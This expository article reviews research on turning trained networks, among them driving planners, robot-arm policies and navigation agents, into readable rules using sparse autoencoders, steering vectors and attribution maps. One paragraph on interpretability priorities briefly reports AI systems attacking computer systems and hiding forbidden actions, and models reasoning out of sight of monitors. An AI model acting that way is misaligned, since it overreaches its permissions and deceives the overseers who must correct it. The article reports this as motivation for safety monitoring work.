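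Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, removed the board by using Atari networks that read the console's 128 bytes of memory. Opus 5.5 still named three of the four games and was right in 14 of 20 attempts. So the model can reach an answer without a map of the board, although it could have learned what many of these bytes mean from lists that researchers have published. For simple control tasks, the model often just named the standard benchmark with the same number of inputs and outputs.

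Repairing a trained network does not necessarily require understanding it. Astra changed 3.5 per cent of the weights in a network whose simulated car always stalled at a ramp, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Kundu obtained similar repairs from Opus 5.5, including one for the car that has to rock its way out of a valley, which went from never succeeding to always succeeding. Every network that Opus 5.5 repaired in this way ended up implementing a textbook controller, which a model can write over the old policy without finding out what that policy was.

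### Handwritten digits

The Breakout network receives the ball's position as an input, so it doesn't have to find the ball in an image. Goworek and colleagues tried a task that is almost entirely perception, recognising handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. Astra again wrote all the weights in one reply, without seeing any of the images.

| Classifier | Digits recognised |
|---|---|
| Networks written by Astra (average of three) | 50% |
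| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82% |
| Trained network of the same design | 97% |

Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time, so Astra's general knowledge of what digits look like was useful. Its networks detected strokes, loops and patches of ink and compared them with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. They recognised 0s and 1s fairly well but at most 23 per cent of 9s. When the researchers asked for networks that read digits turned on their side, these scored about the same, so Astra was probably not recalling a network it had seen.

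Written weights can achieve more than 50 per cent accuracy. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, gave the newer Claude Fable 5.2 a small convolutional network with 5,994 weights and let it revise them for 50 rounds. After each round, the model received data on how often its network had mistaken each digit for another. In the best of three runs, accuracy rose from 71 to 91 per cent. The other two runs ended at 88 and 91 per cent.

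How that run improved matters more for translation than its final score. Hand-designed detectors for features such as loops and corners raised the score to 83 per cent by round 18. The next large gain, to 89 per cent, came when the model rebuilt the classifier using measurements from testing its networks on the training images. It used 22 of the 50 rounds for such measurements. The weights had begun to reflect how people write digits, which nobody could have derived from the rules of the task.

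A perceptual task can therefore have a short procedure but no short set of rules. The procedure "Choose the digit whose average image is most similar" recognises 82 per cent of digits, but it requires ten average images of 784 pixels each, or 7,840 measured numbers. This case is unusually readable because a person can look at the ten images and see blurred digits. The trained network is 15 percentage points more accurate, and that gain depends on weights that nobody in these studies tried to translate.

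Changes in viewpoint, lighting and furniture make camera images of buildings vary far more than centred digits, so the measured part of a navigation agent's vision is probably much larger. This is an extrapolation, because Lehmann's games had colours and shapes that a model could work out exactly from the code that drew them, and Lehmann names natural images as a test still to be done.

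## A self-driving planner broken into sparse features

A self-driving car has to choose its path from street scenes, which vary far more than handwritten digits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) looked for readable parts inside the car's planner. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that yielded lasting labels in the robot-arm model OpenVLA when single units did not.

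### From steering commands to scored trajectories

In end-to-end driving, one trained network replaces the separate modules for perception, planning and control that engineers used to build by hand. Modern work on this approach began in 2016 with *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, in which Bojarski and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to turn images from a front-facing camera into steering commands. A year later, some of them tried to explain such a network with heatmaps of the pixels that influenced its steering. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, object that such heatmaps show which part of an image mattered but not what the network has learned to represent.

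Later networks plan a trajectory for the next few seconds. Some predict only one trajectory, even when several would be good. If a car could pass an obstacle on either side, a network trained to stay close to both paths may plan one between them, straight into the obstacle. To avoid this, other planners score many candidate trajectories and pick the best. The candidates come from a fixed list, or the network generates them for each scene.

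Companies such as Wayve now run end-to-end models on public streets. Some recent models include a large language model that describes the scene or gives reasons for a manoeuvre. Gagvani and colleagues point out that this text is an additional output and does not identify the internal features that produced the trajectory.

### One vector for the whole decision

Their own planner, the Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer (SMTS), has three inputs: an image from the front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and the *route intent*, which is straight, left or right. The motion record has 96 numbers. Route intent adds three, with a 1 for the intended direction and 0 for the other two. A linear layer turns these 99 numbers into a *query*, a vector of 384 numbers.

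A pretrained vision transformer, whose weights stay fixed, and a small trained adapter turn the image into 1,024 more vectors, one per patch. Four transformer blocks then update the query with information from these patches. The researchers fed past motion into the network only through the query to keep SMTS from planning without the camera image, since earlier research had shown that planners can score well on recorded driving from past motion alone.

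The planner generates 50 candidate trajectories from the final query. Each is a list of 20 pairs of acceleration and turning rate, one pair for every quarter-second. Ordinary formulas for motion convert these into positions. For example, a car moving at 10 metres per second with an acceleration of −2 travels 2.5 metres in the first quarter-second and slows to 9.5. A scoring network estimates each trajectory's average distance from the one the recorded car took, and the planner selects the trajectory with the lowest estimate.

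These last formulas and the choice of the lowest score are already human-readable rules. Only the blocks that build the query and the layers that turn it into accelerations and scores need translating.

On the Waymo recordings, which focus on rare situations, the chosen trajectory was off by 1.40 metres on average, slightly less than for three comparable planners. Every test compared plans with recordings and SMTS never controlled a car, so the tests cannot show how an error would build up as the car moved.

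### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE learns a dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Gagvani and colleagues first centre the query and scale it to length 1, which gives x. The encoder then computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W x, k))

Multiplying x by the encoder's weights W gives one score per feature. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU removes any negative ones that remain. The decoder multiplies each surviving score by that feature's direction and adds the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training reduces the reconstruction loss

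‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

averaged over many activations. A smaller second term makes features that have long been inactive reconstruct what the others missed, so that fewer of them stay unused.

This example uses an activation of three numbers, (0.1, 0.7, 0.7), and a dictionary of four features with k = 2. It omits the scaling to length 1, and the feature names are only illustrative, since training doesn't supply any.

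| Feature | Direction | Score | Value after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | (1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Slow | (0, 1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red light | (0, 0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Parked car | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.62 | 0 |

The reconstruction is (0, 0.7, 0.7), and the loss is 0.01 / 0.99, or about 1 per cent. "Slow, red light" is much easier to read than the original numbers, but the reconstruction omits the weak sign of a left turn, and the loss does not measure whether the planner needed it.

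The SAE for SMTS has 384 features, of which at most 24 are active at once. This is one feature for each number in the query, whereas Ahmed and colleagues used four per input number in their robot-arm dictionaries. If the planner stores more than 384 features in superposition, this dictionary is too small to include them all.

### Four clusters and an input the planner already had

Gagvani and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active in the same scenes. They left out features active in fewer than 0.5 per cent or more than 50 per cent of scenes, linked any two whose on-off patterns had a correlation of at least 0.35, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave four clusters. The scenes that activated them most strongly showed slow driving straight ahead (64 features), slow left turns (36), fast driving straight ahead (34) and slow right turns (27). A different clustering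 method put 94.3 per cent of features in the same groups, but lowering the correlation threshold to 0.20 merged almost all the features into one cluster.

The researchers then assigned each scene to its most active cluster and labelled each cluster with its most common route intent. The labels matched the true intent in 98.3 per cent of scenes. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight, 92.9 for left and 86.4 for right. Given these figures, roughly 77 to 90 per cent of the scenes must have been straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right that often.

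More importantly, the planner receives route intent as an input, so finding it in the query is weak evidence of a discovered rule. Even a network with random weights can pass on much of its input, as happened with the untrained indoor agents. The same objection applies to speed, which is part of the motion record. Clustering the features of an untrained SMTS would show how much of this structure comes from training.

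To separate the camera's contribution, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through the planner six times each. They combined every image with all three route intents and with two motion histories, one standing still and one moving at about 6 metres per second. They then divided the variance of the features among the inputs:

| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route intent alone | 26.1% |
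| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Intent and motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with other inputs | 18.5% |

Inputs have a combined effect when the effect of one depends on another, as when a red light changes the features more in a moving car than in a stationary one. The planner clearly uses the camera, but about two-thirds of the variation does not involve the image. The exact shares depend on the test, and using two such different motion histories probably increases the share for motion. Combined effects account for 35 per cent of the variation, which separate rules for the image, the route and the speed would miss.

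### Edited traffic lights and stop signs

Counterfactual edits give more direct evidence about vision because they change the image and leave the other inputs the same. For each of 1,000 scenes, an object detector listed what was visible, a vision-language model proposed at most one plausible change, and an image editor made it. This produced 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light became red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign.

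In one scene, turning the light red strongly changed a small set of features and changed the plan from driving straight ahead to stopping fully. An added stop sign changed a different set and shortened the path. Gagvani and colleagues also show failures, including a clearly visible stop sign that hardly altered the plan and an image in which the editor deleted parked cars while adding the sign. Some features may therefore respond to side effects of the editing. Testing edits that should not matter to a driver, such as repainting a house, would help distinguish these features from ones that respond to lights and signs.

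If the planner brakes because a feature registers a red light, raising that feature by hand should also make it brake. The researchers increased one feature at a time by up to twice its typical size, decoded the changed features back into a query, and let the planner continue. For the features that had responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, braking changed in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the effect. This alignment seems weak, though the paper calls it moderate.

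### Steering the plan

Some single features have reliable effects. Feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where the researchers tested it, by 0.72 standard deviations on average. Feature 326 shifted the car's final sideways position in the same direction in 95 per cent of scenes. The best feature for curvature was less dependable, at 64 per cent. Each of these is the best of 340 active features for its purpose, so these results are not typical.

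Feature 137 belongs to the cluster for *fast driving straight ahead*, but raising it makes the car brake. Someone who named the feature after its cluster would be unlikely to predict this effect. To check for such mismatches across 270 features, Gagvani and colleagues compared whether each feature usually accompanies more or less of a behaviour with whether raising it produces more or less of that behaviour.

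| Behaviour | Same direction | Correlation between association and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final sideways position | 59.7% | 0.686 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.434 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.289 |

The correlations for position and braking show that strong associations give some information about effects. For curvature, the associations give the wrong direction for the effect more often than not. If we wrote a rule using the scenes where a feature is active as the condition and what the car usually does there as the action, the action would often be wrong.

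The features also helped correct the planner's choices. Gagvani and colleagues trained a small network, the adapter, to predict the error in each trajectory's score from the SAE features, the trajectory and the original score. Correcting the scores reduced the average error of the chosen trajectory by 3.44 per cent, or about 5 centimetres. But an adapter that received the original query instead of the features reduced it by 2.74 per cent, and one with an encoder trained from scratch reduced it by 2.86 per cent. Most of the gain therefore comes from having an adapter rather than from the SAE features. The adapter is itself a neural network that nobody has translated into rules.

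### Why a list of features is not a set of rules

A named feature can serve as one term in a rule. "Red light ahead" could appear in a rule for stopping, staying stopped, or turning right after a stop where the law allows it. The rule must also specify how the red light combines with speed, route and other traffic to produce a particular acceleration. In SMTS, that depends on the layers after the query, which the study steers but does not translate into rules.

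The Sokoban researchers read such combinations from the weights that connect channels. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why this can fail even with a perfect list of features. When features share dimensions, so do the connections between them. In the pentagon of five features described earlier, a braking unit that reads the "red light" direction with a weight of 1 automatically reads each neighbouring feature with a weight of 0.31. If one neighbour is "motorway", a person reading the weights sees a link between motorways and braking, even if a threshold in the braking unit cancels its effect. Turner and colleagues call connections that are irrelevant or harmful to a model's behaviour *interference weights*. They also mention that many connections between features in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across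 millions of words and word fragments.

Features can also split a quantity that a rule should treat as one. Motzkus and Bernhard found several features for a car ahead, which differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour. A rule such as "Brake harder the closer the car ahead is" would become a list of separate cases if written with these features. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes features with several coordinates, so that one feature can represent a whole position or gripper opening.

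The evidence that this makes control simpler is mixed. To redirect a robot arm through its image features, the researchers had to edit about 20 three-coordinate features, or about 61 numbers, compared with 36 numbers for ordinary features. The edit reproduced 84.6 per cent of the intended effect, compared with 97.3 per cent using ordinary features. Still, 20 meaningful groups could be easier to read than 36 fragments.

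### From features to driving scores

Motzkus and Bernhard's *Driving the Wrong Way* applied SAEs to end-to-end driving in July 2026, before the work of Gagvani and colleagues, who believed they were the first. It also comes closer to rules than their work does, because it connects features to particular consequences. One of the two planners it examines, GTRS, has a separate output, or *head*, for each part of a standard driving score, such as progress, collisions and compliance with traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard placed their SAE just before these heads, where the network has one vector for every candidate trajectory.

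They measured how much a feature matters to a head by setting the feature to its average value:

influence = average of | head's output − head's output with the feature at its average |

A group of features for a car ahead influenced every head, including the one for traffic lights. The researchers think the planner learned that a close car in front often means a junction or a light. This would be useful for an engineer to find, since a car ahead does not make it legal to cross a red light.

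Each link joins a condition to an outcome, as a rule does. But this measure averages absolute values over scenes, so it doesn't show the direction of the effect or when it occurs. The effect depends on the circumstances. When Motzkus and Bernhard repeated the analysis for trajectories that would hit the car ahead, the same features had a much stronger influence on the collision heads.

One finding about the other planner, iPAD, does translate into a short rule that anyone can test: "Ignore the rear camera." Removing that camera did not change the features, and the researchers found no measurable path from it to the prediction.

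Motzkus and Bernhard then turned off three features in GTRS. One had a negative influence on several heads, and the other two were closely correlated with that feature.

| Measure (higher is better) | With SAE | With three features silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

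The overall score also exceeds the 0.524 of the planner without an SAE. The car drives more cautiously and doesn't get as far. The repair is useful and takes little effort, but Motzkus and Bernhard do not name the three features, so we learn little about why the planner took the risks. They think a complete dictionary with a clear meaning for every feature is generally unattainable.

### Robot arms and unfamiliar tasks

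A driving planner performs a single task, so researchers have little chance to check whether a feature keeps its meaning in another. Robot-arm policies perform many tasks, and researchers who study them distinguish *general* features, which are active across many episodes, from *memorised* ones, which *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes as specific to particular episodes, objects or short pieces of a movement. A rule that used a memorised feature would hardly apply outside the recordings it came from.

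According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study by Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in two hundred in OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these low shares to the earlier study's method, which averaged the activations for all image patches, words and parts of the coming action before fitting the SAE. This averaging mixes information that the policy keeps separate.

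*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) gives this explanation some support. In the robot model π0.5, averaging over the parts of the coming action before applying an SAE cut the success rate from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. Another model, SmolVLA, still worked with averaging, so the problem depends on the architecture.

Ahmed and colleagues fitted their SAE to each part separately and kept a feature's label only if the fact it named was true at least 90 per cent of the time the feature was active. Some OpenVLA labels passed this test on an unseen task, which shows that general features exist and that a better method can find them. It does not show that *most* features are general, because the test counts the labels that pass and does not measure what share of all features should have one.

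Even a name that survives scrutiny can misidentify what a feature represents. Grant and colleagues point out that objects and their usual positions vary together in the training data, so a feature for one is hard to tell from a feature for the other. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the model was processing the scene for another. The arm followed the first task's path in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. In a test with a physical arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up the wrong block. A feature that seems to represent "reach for the bowl" may therefore represent "go to where the bowl used to be", which would translate into a different rule.

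SAEs can also lose information that a policy needs, like the left turn in the example. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that reconstructions from a middle layer of OpenVLA captured 99.9 per cent of the variance, yet replacing the real activations with them cut the robot's success rate from 68 per cent to zero. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can select the wrong value, and the mistakes accumulate. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time with reconstructed activations. Researchers therefore need to run the policy with an SAE's reconstructions, because a low reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee that the policy will still work.

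Ahmed and colleagues also tested how well named features explain failures. In four simulated tasks with π0.5, a monitor that used only these features caught 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successful episodes. A language model then described each failure from the record of active features, but for OpenVLA it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. The researchers attribute the errors to a list of concepts that covers too few phases of the tasks.

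### Different dictionaries for the same network

If a dictionary listed the features the network itself uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that two language-model SAEs differing only in their random starting weights shared just 30 per cent of their features in one case. SAEs with a TopK rule, like the one for SMTS, depended more on the starting weights than an older type. Gagvani and colleagues report a single random seed, so it is unknown whether feature 137 would reappear in a second dictionary. Ahmed and colleagues found that two dictionaries for OpenVLA shared 81 to 83 per cent of their *named* features, though features that pass a strict naming test may be more stable than the rest.

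The size of the dictionary also matters, because a larger one preserved the driving score better but had less readable features. With 256 features, the SAE that Motzkus and Bernhard chose had single features that closely tracked speed, acceleration and driving command, with an average correlation of 0.85. With 1,024 features, the driving score was 0.552 instead of 0.497, but the average correlation dropped to 0.76.

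Some researchers question whether networks need a dictionary at all. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a single unit in a language model contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers mistook ordinary design problems for superposition. In an image network whose last layer had seemed unreadable, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's units were easy to interpret after the network's design was improved.

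Neither study covers driving. The SMTS query is also part of a transformer's main data stream, where individual coordinates need not mean anything, so this approach would have to start with the units inside the four blocks. If those units are readable, a translation could use the planner's own weights instead of an SAE's approximation.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks. The aim was to decompose a network into interpretable components, which correspond closely to features, and to describe how they interact to produce behaviour, which corresponds closely to rules. The team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months.

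Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, while methods that translate internal activity into text are improving. Lindsey also considers the work urgent because AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so their written output is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic already uses monitors based on internal activity, although the team does not yet trust them as a main safeguard.

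Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams were judging where effort would produce results soonest, and they mostly study language models far larger than SMTS. Their decisions do not show that a small planner is impossible to translate into rules. But the case for monitoring also applies to driving, since a planner like SMTS writes down no reasoning. An engineer could use its features to detect that a plan ignores a red light long before anyone has worked out the planner's full rule for braking.

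## Agents that follow written instructions

The driving planner SMTS receives its route as one of three codes, for straight, left and right. A vision-language navigation model instead receives a sentence, such as "leave the bedroom, turn right and wait by the sofa". These models might seem easier to translate into rules because they read and write words, and some even write down reasons for their moves. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far of what drives their choices. It covers the models CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA.

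### From a sentence and past images to a move

Engineers build such an agent from a vision-language model, a large network that has already learned from images and text to write about pictures. Further training teaches it to write movements. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwareVLN*, describe an agent with a single colour camera and no depth or position sensor. At each step it works as follows:

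1. A vision encoder turns eight images, spaced evenly over the journey so far, into vectors.
2. These vectors join the instruction and the agent's latest written reasoning in one long sequence. The text enters as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words.
3. A transformer processes the sequence and scores two special tokens, one for reasoning and one for acting. The higher score wins.
4. If acting wins, the model writes a movement such as "move forward 75 cm", and ordinary code splits it into three steps of 25 centimetres. If reasoning wins, it writes a description of the scene, an assessment of its progress and a plan. This text becomes part of the input at later steps.

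CorrectNav and NaVILA also write their movements as text, but without the reasoning. *Ground Slow, Move Fast* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes DualVLN, which divides the work between two networks. A vision-language model picks a point in the image to head for and adds a *latent goal*, a set of unlabeled numbers. A second network turns both into a path.

Starting from a pretrained model makes translation harder in two ways. First, the model is much larger. DualVLN's vision-language model has 18,944 units in the feed-forward part of each layer, whereas the Sokoban network had 96 channels in all. Second, most of what the weights store comes from text and pictures unrelated to walking through a house, so a translator has to find out which of these inherited concepts affect the agent's movements.

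### Blurring images and deleting words

Makowski and colleagues first tested which inputs the movements depend on. Their main method was to blur a random group of image regions, run the model again, and measure how far the new path departed from the old one in position and heading. After many repetitions, they scored each region by the average change over the runs in which it was blurred.

Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C, and only A affects the path. Hiding A and B changes the path by 0.4, as does hiding A and C, while hiding B and C changes nothing. A scores 0.4, but B and C each score 0.2 because they were sometimes hidden together with A, so only the ranking of the regions is informative.

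The researchers compared these maps with integrated gradients, the method used earlier on the CoinRun network. Here it measures how much each input raises the probability of the text the model wrote. For 200 decision points, people marked the parts of the image that mattered for the next move. *Precision* is the share of a map's highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the marked parts.

| Model | Blurring, top 1% of pixels | Integrated gradients, top 1% | Blurring, top 50% |
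|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The study gives no score for a map of random pixels, but the last column sets a lower limit on that score. If 40 per cent of the top half of AwareVLN's pixels are inside the marked parts, those parts must fill at least 20 per cent of the image. Random pixels would then score at least 0.20, and perhaps nearly 0.40. The maps are probably better than chance, but by less than a score of 0.60 suggests.

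A low score is also hard to interpret, because the map may be wrong about the model, or it may correctly show that the model relies on something a person would ignore. Makowski and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and suggest that the models learned accidental correlations from limited training data.

Researchers deleted one, three or five words at a time from the instructions in 100 samples. CorrectNav's most influential word was in the part of the instruction that people had marked as relevant in 51 per cent of cases, and NaVILA's in 34 per cent. In 48 per cent of AwareVLN's cases, no deletion changed the path. The remaining words, the images and the agent's earlier reasoning were apparently enough to produce the same path, but a map of single deletions cannot show how these inputs combine to determine it.

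Next, the researchers blurred the agents' stored images, starting with the oldest, and let the agents navigate whole routes in simulation.

| Share of stored images blurred | CorrectNav | DualVLN | AwareVLN | NaVILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 48.5% | 58.2% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 49.3% | 48.5% |
| 90% | 35.8% | 21.6% | 15.7% | 14.2% |

Success rates fell by only 1.5 to 9 percentage points when half the images were blurred. DualVLN did slightly better with 40 per cent of its images blurred than with none. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 134 routes, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

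More surprisingly, sensitivity to blurring did not predict success. When the researchers kept the agents on the correct route and looked only at the next move, blurring changed CorrectNav's moves considerably and AwareVLN's less. Yet CorrectNav's success fell the least at 90 per cent, and AwareVLN's fell the most. A changed move may still be right, and an agent may recover from a wrong one. Conversely, a small error that looks harmless on the correct route can lead the agent to places where the missing images matter.

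### Why a map of important pixels is not a rule

A map can show that the stairs mattered for a move, but not whether the rule was "climb the stairs", "walk past the stairs" or "turn away from the stairs". It also doesn't show the condition under which the rule applies.

Token Activation Map scores each image patch by how strongly it supports the token the model wrote. Its maps can stay almost the same when the relevant part of the instruction changes. In *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that maps from different stages of the same journey had an average similarity of 96.8 per cent, so the map for leaving a room looked almost the same as the map for stopping at a couch. Makowski and colleagues found that the method located objects such as stairs and doors well but gave scattered results for "move forward", which does not correspond to any one thing in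 the image.

Yao and colleagues designed a method that links each image patch to particular words of the instruction and gives more weight to past images from the same stage. The similarity between maps from different stages dropped to 57.4 per cent. This alone does not show that the maps are more accurate, since the method was meant to produce different maps at different stages. A better test is to hide the highlighted patches and measure how much less probable the chosen action becomes, compared with hiding random patches. On one set of routes, the new method scored 0.32, against 0.18 for the best older method. On another, the two were nearly equal, at 0.285 and 0.278.

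Linking a map to the words of an instruction can bring it closer to a rule. In one failure, the instruction was to pass a stove on the way into the dining room, but the agent turned towards the stove. The map located the stove correctly, but the score for "stove" was much higher than the score for "passing by". This suggests the agent found the landmark and neglected the verb. This diagnosis is useful, but it comes from three failures chosen as illustrations, and nobody tested it by strengthening the neglected words to see whether the agent then walked past the stove.

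### Units labelled by the words they promote

In a language model, some weights can be labelled with words directly. Each transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which computes thousands of activations and multiplies them by a weight matrix. The result is a sum with one term per unit:

output = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + z₃v₃ + …

Here zⱼ is the activation of unit j, which changes with the input, and vⱼ, called the unit's *value vector*, is a column of the weight matrix, which is fixed after training. At its last step, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final vector by that token's stored vector. Multiplying a value vector by the same stored vectors shows which tokens the unit promotes.

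For example, suppose a unit's value vector is (2, −1) and the stored vectors are (1, 0) for "left", (−1, 0.5) for "right" and (0, 1) for "stop". The dot products are 2, −2.5 and −1, so the unit promotes "left" and suppresses "right". At an activation of 3, it adds 6 to the score for "left", unless a later layer changes its contribution.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) applied this method to robot arms in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the method needs no recorded robot data. In the vision-language model underlying the robot model π0, they found a value vector that promotes words for mice and keyboards and another that promotes the names of stock-photo websites. They sampled ten value vectors per layer and counted those in which at least four of the top 30 tokens followed a common pattern. The count was about the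 same before and after robot training, although the trained model outputs only codes for movements.

To test whether such units affect movement, the researchers fixed the activations of chosen groups at a set value. In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved 28 per cent further on average when they fixed "fast" units than when they fixed "slow" ones. With a physical arm, the "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the smallest movements, while the "high", "fast" and random groups had little effect. In the speed test, the arm executed only the unsteered movements, which the researchers compared with those the steered model would have made. The results therefore do not show how an arm behaves when it moves slowly throughout a task.

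Makowski and colleagues applied the method to DualVLN. Its language model writes arrow symbols for directions, but the units that promote the words "forward", "left" and "right" survived the navigation training. They set the activations of one group of units to 10 and those of the opposing group to −10, and counted the resulting movements:

| Change in the number of | With "forward" units up and "turn" units down | With "left" units up and "right" units down |
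|---|---|---|
| Left turns | −19.3% | +7.8% |
| Right turns | −0.8% | −3.0% |
| Forward moves | +3.2% | +0.8% |

Every change predicted from the labels has the right sign, which is encouraging for a model whose movements come from a separate network. But the experiment covered only five episodes, and several of the changes are small. An agent that leaves its route also has to make different turns afterwards, so one unusual episode could account for much of the effect. Häon and colleagues compared their results with those for random units, but this study reports no such comparison for this test.

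Even a reliable label describes only what a unit promotes when it is active. A rule must also specify what activates the unit, which depends on all the earlier layers that process the images and the instruction. Häon and colleagues also warn that one group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector aligned with "up" in one context may behave differently in another.

### Steering an agent towards reasoning

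In their most practical experiment, Makowski and colleagues tested how a different camera affects AwareVLN's choice between reasoning and acting. In simulation, they replaced the camera used in training with a lower, wide-angle one like their robot's. The share of calls in which the agent wrote out its reasoning fell from 12 to 3 per cent.

They tried to restore it by steering. They averaged the hidden activations at the first output token over cases where the agent reasoned, did the same for cases where it acted, and subtracted the second average from the first. This is the same kind of difference vector that others had used on the maze-solving mouse. They then added a multiple of it to the activations of one layer, in 306 situations with the new camera:

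| Multiple added | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, with the difference vector | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Reasoning, with a random vector | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The random vectors show that not just any disturbance makes the agent reason. The direction clearly controls whether the agent reasons, but it does not explain why the new camera suppressed reasoning, and a rule for that choice would have to state why.

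AwareVLN reasons whenever the score for one token exceeds the score for another, so a programmer could also get the same output more simply, by inserting the reasoning token by hand. If that worked as well as steering with the vector, the vector would be only an indirect way to trigger reasoning. The vector would have to do more than that if the steered agent wrote better reasoning or chose better moves than one given the token by hand. Makowski and colleagues do not report this comparison.

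More reasoning does not always improve an agent's performance. When Guo and colleagues made AwareVLN reason at every step, its success rate in simulation fell from 65.4 to 63.8 per cent. *AdaNav*, a paper on a different navigation system, also reports that reasoning at fixed steps often harms performance. That system instead reasons when it is uncertain about its next action.

### What a second attempt contributes

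Makowski and colleagues then tested steering on a real robot, in more than 40 trials across eight scenes. AwareVLN succeeded in 37.2 per cent of trials without steering and in 74.4 per cent with it. Both figures come from the same trials. Each trial began without steering, and if an operator saw the agent commit to a wrong choice or get stuck in a loop, the researchers switched steering on and the agent continued.

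The percentages are consistent with 43 trials. The agent succeeded by itself in 16 and, after steering, recovered in 16 of the 27 it had failed, for a total of 32 successes. Because only failed trials were steered, steering could not lower the success rate. The results do not show how often an agent steered from the start would succeed.

The second figure also includes help from the operator, who told the system when something had gone wrong. The researchers report no trials in which failed agents continued without steering, so the effect of steering can't be separated from that of a second chance. An agent stuck in a loop might have stayed there, in which case steering accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but an agent that had taken a wrong turn might sometimes have found its own way back.

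A later study, *Verify then Steer*, included this control for another agent, NaVIDA, which sometimes stops in the wrong place. Hou, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise likely failures from the model's activations. When the agent tried to stop and the probe predicted a failure, the system cancelled the stop. It then either let the agent continue as before or first deleted some of its oldest images.

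| Version of the agent | Success, R2R-CE routes | Success, RxR-CE routes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| Continues with all its images | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| Continues after losing a random share of old images | 64.7% | 60.3% |
| Continues after losing a share chosen by a learned selector | 67.0% | 63.2% |

Letting the agents continue, with no other change, produced about a third of the total gain on the first set of routes and 40 per cent on the second. These shares cannot be applied to the robot trials, because the agents, failures and kind of steering all differ. But they show that a second chance can account for a substantial part of an improvement.

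Hou and colleagues chose to delete images because of a pattern in NaVIDA's attention, which determines how much a transformer draws on each part of its input. They divided each instruction into parts, numbered their positions from 0 for the first to 1 for the last, and averaged these positions, weighted by the attention each part received. If four parts receive 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the attention, the average is 0.67. When the average was near 1, the agent had covered a mean of 80 per cent of the distance to the goal in successful journeys but only 18 per cent in failed ones. When the researchers replaced images from off the route with plain grey ones, the average moved back in more than 91 per cent of tests.

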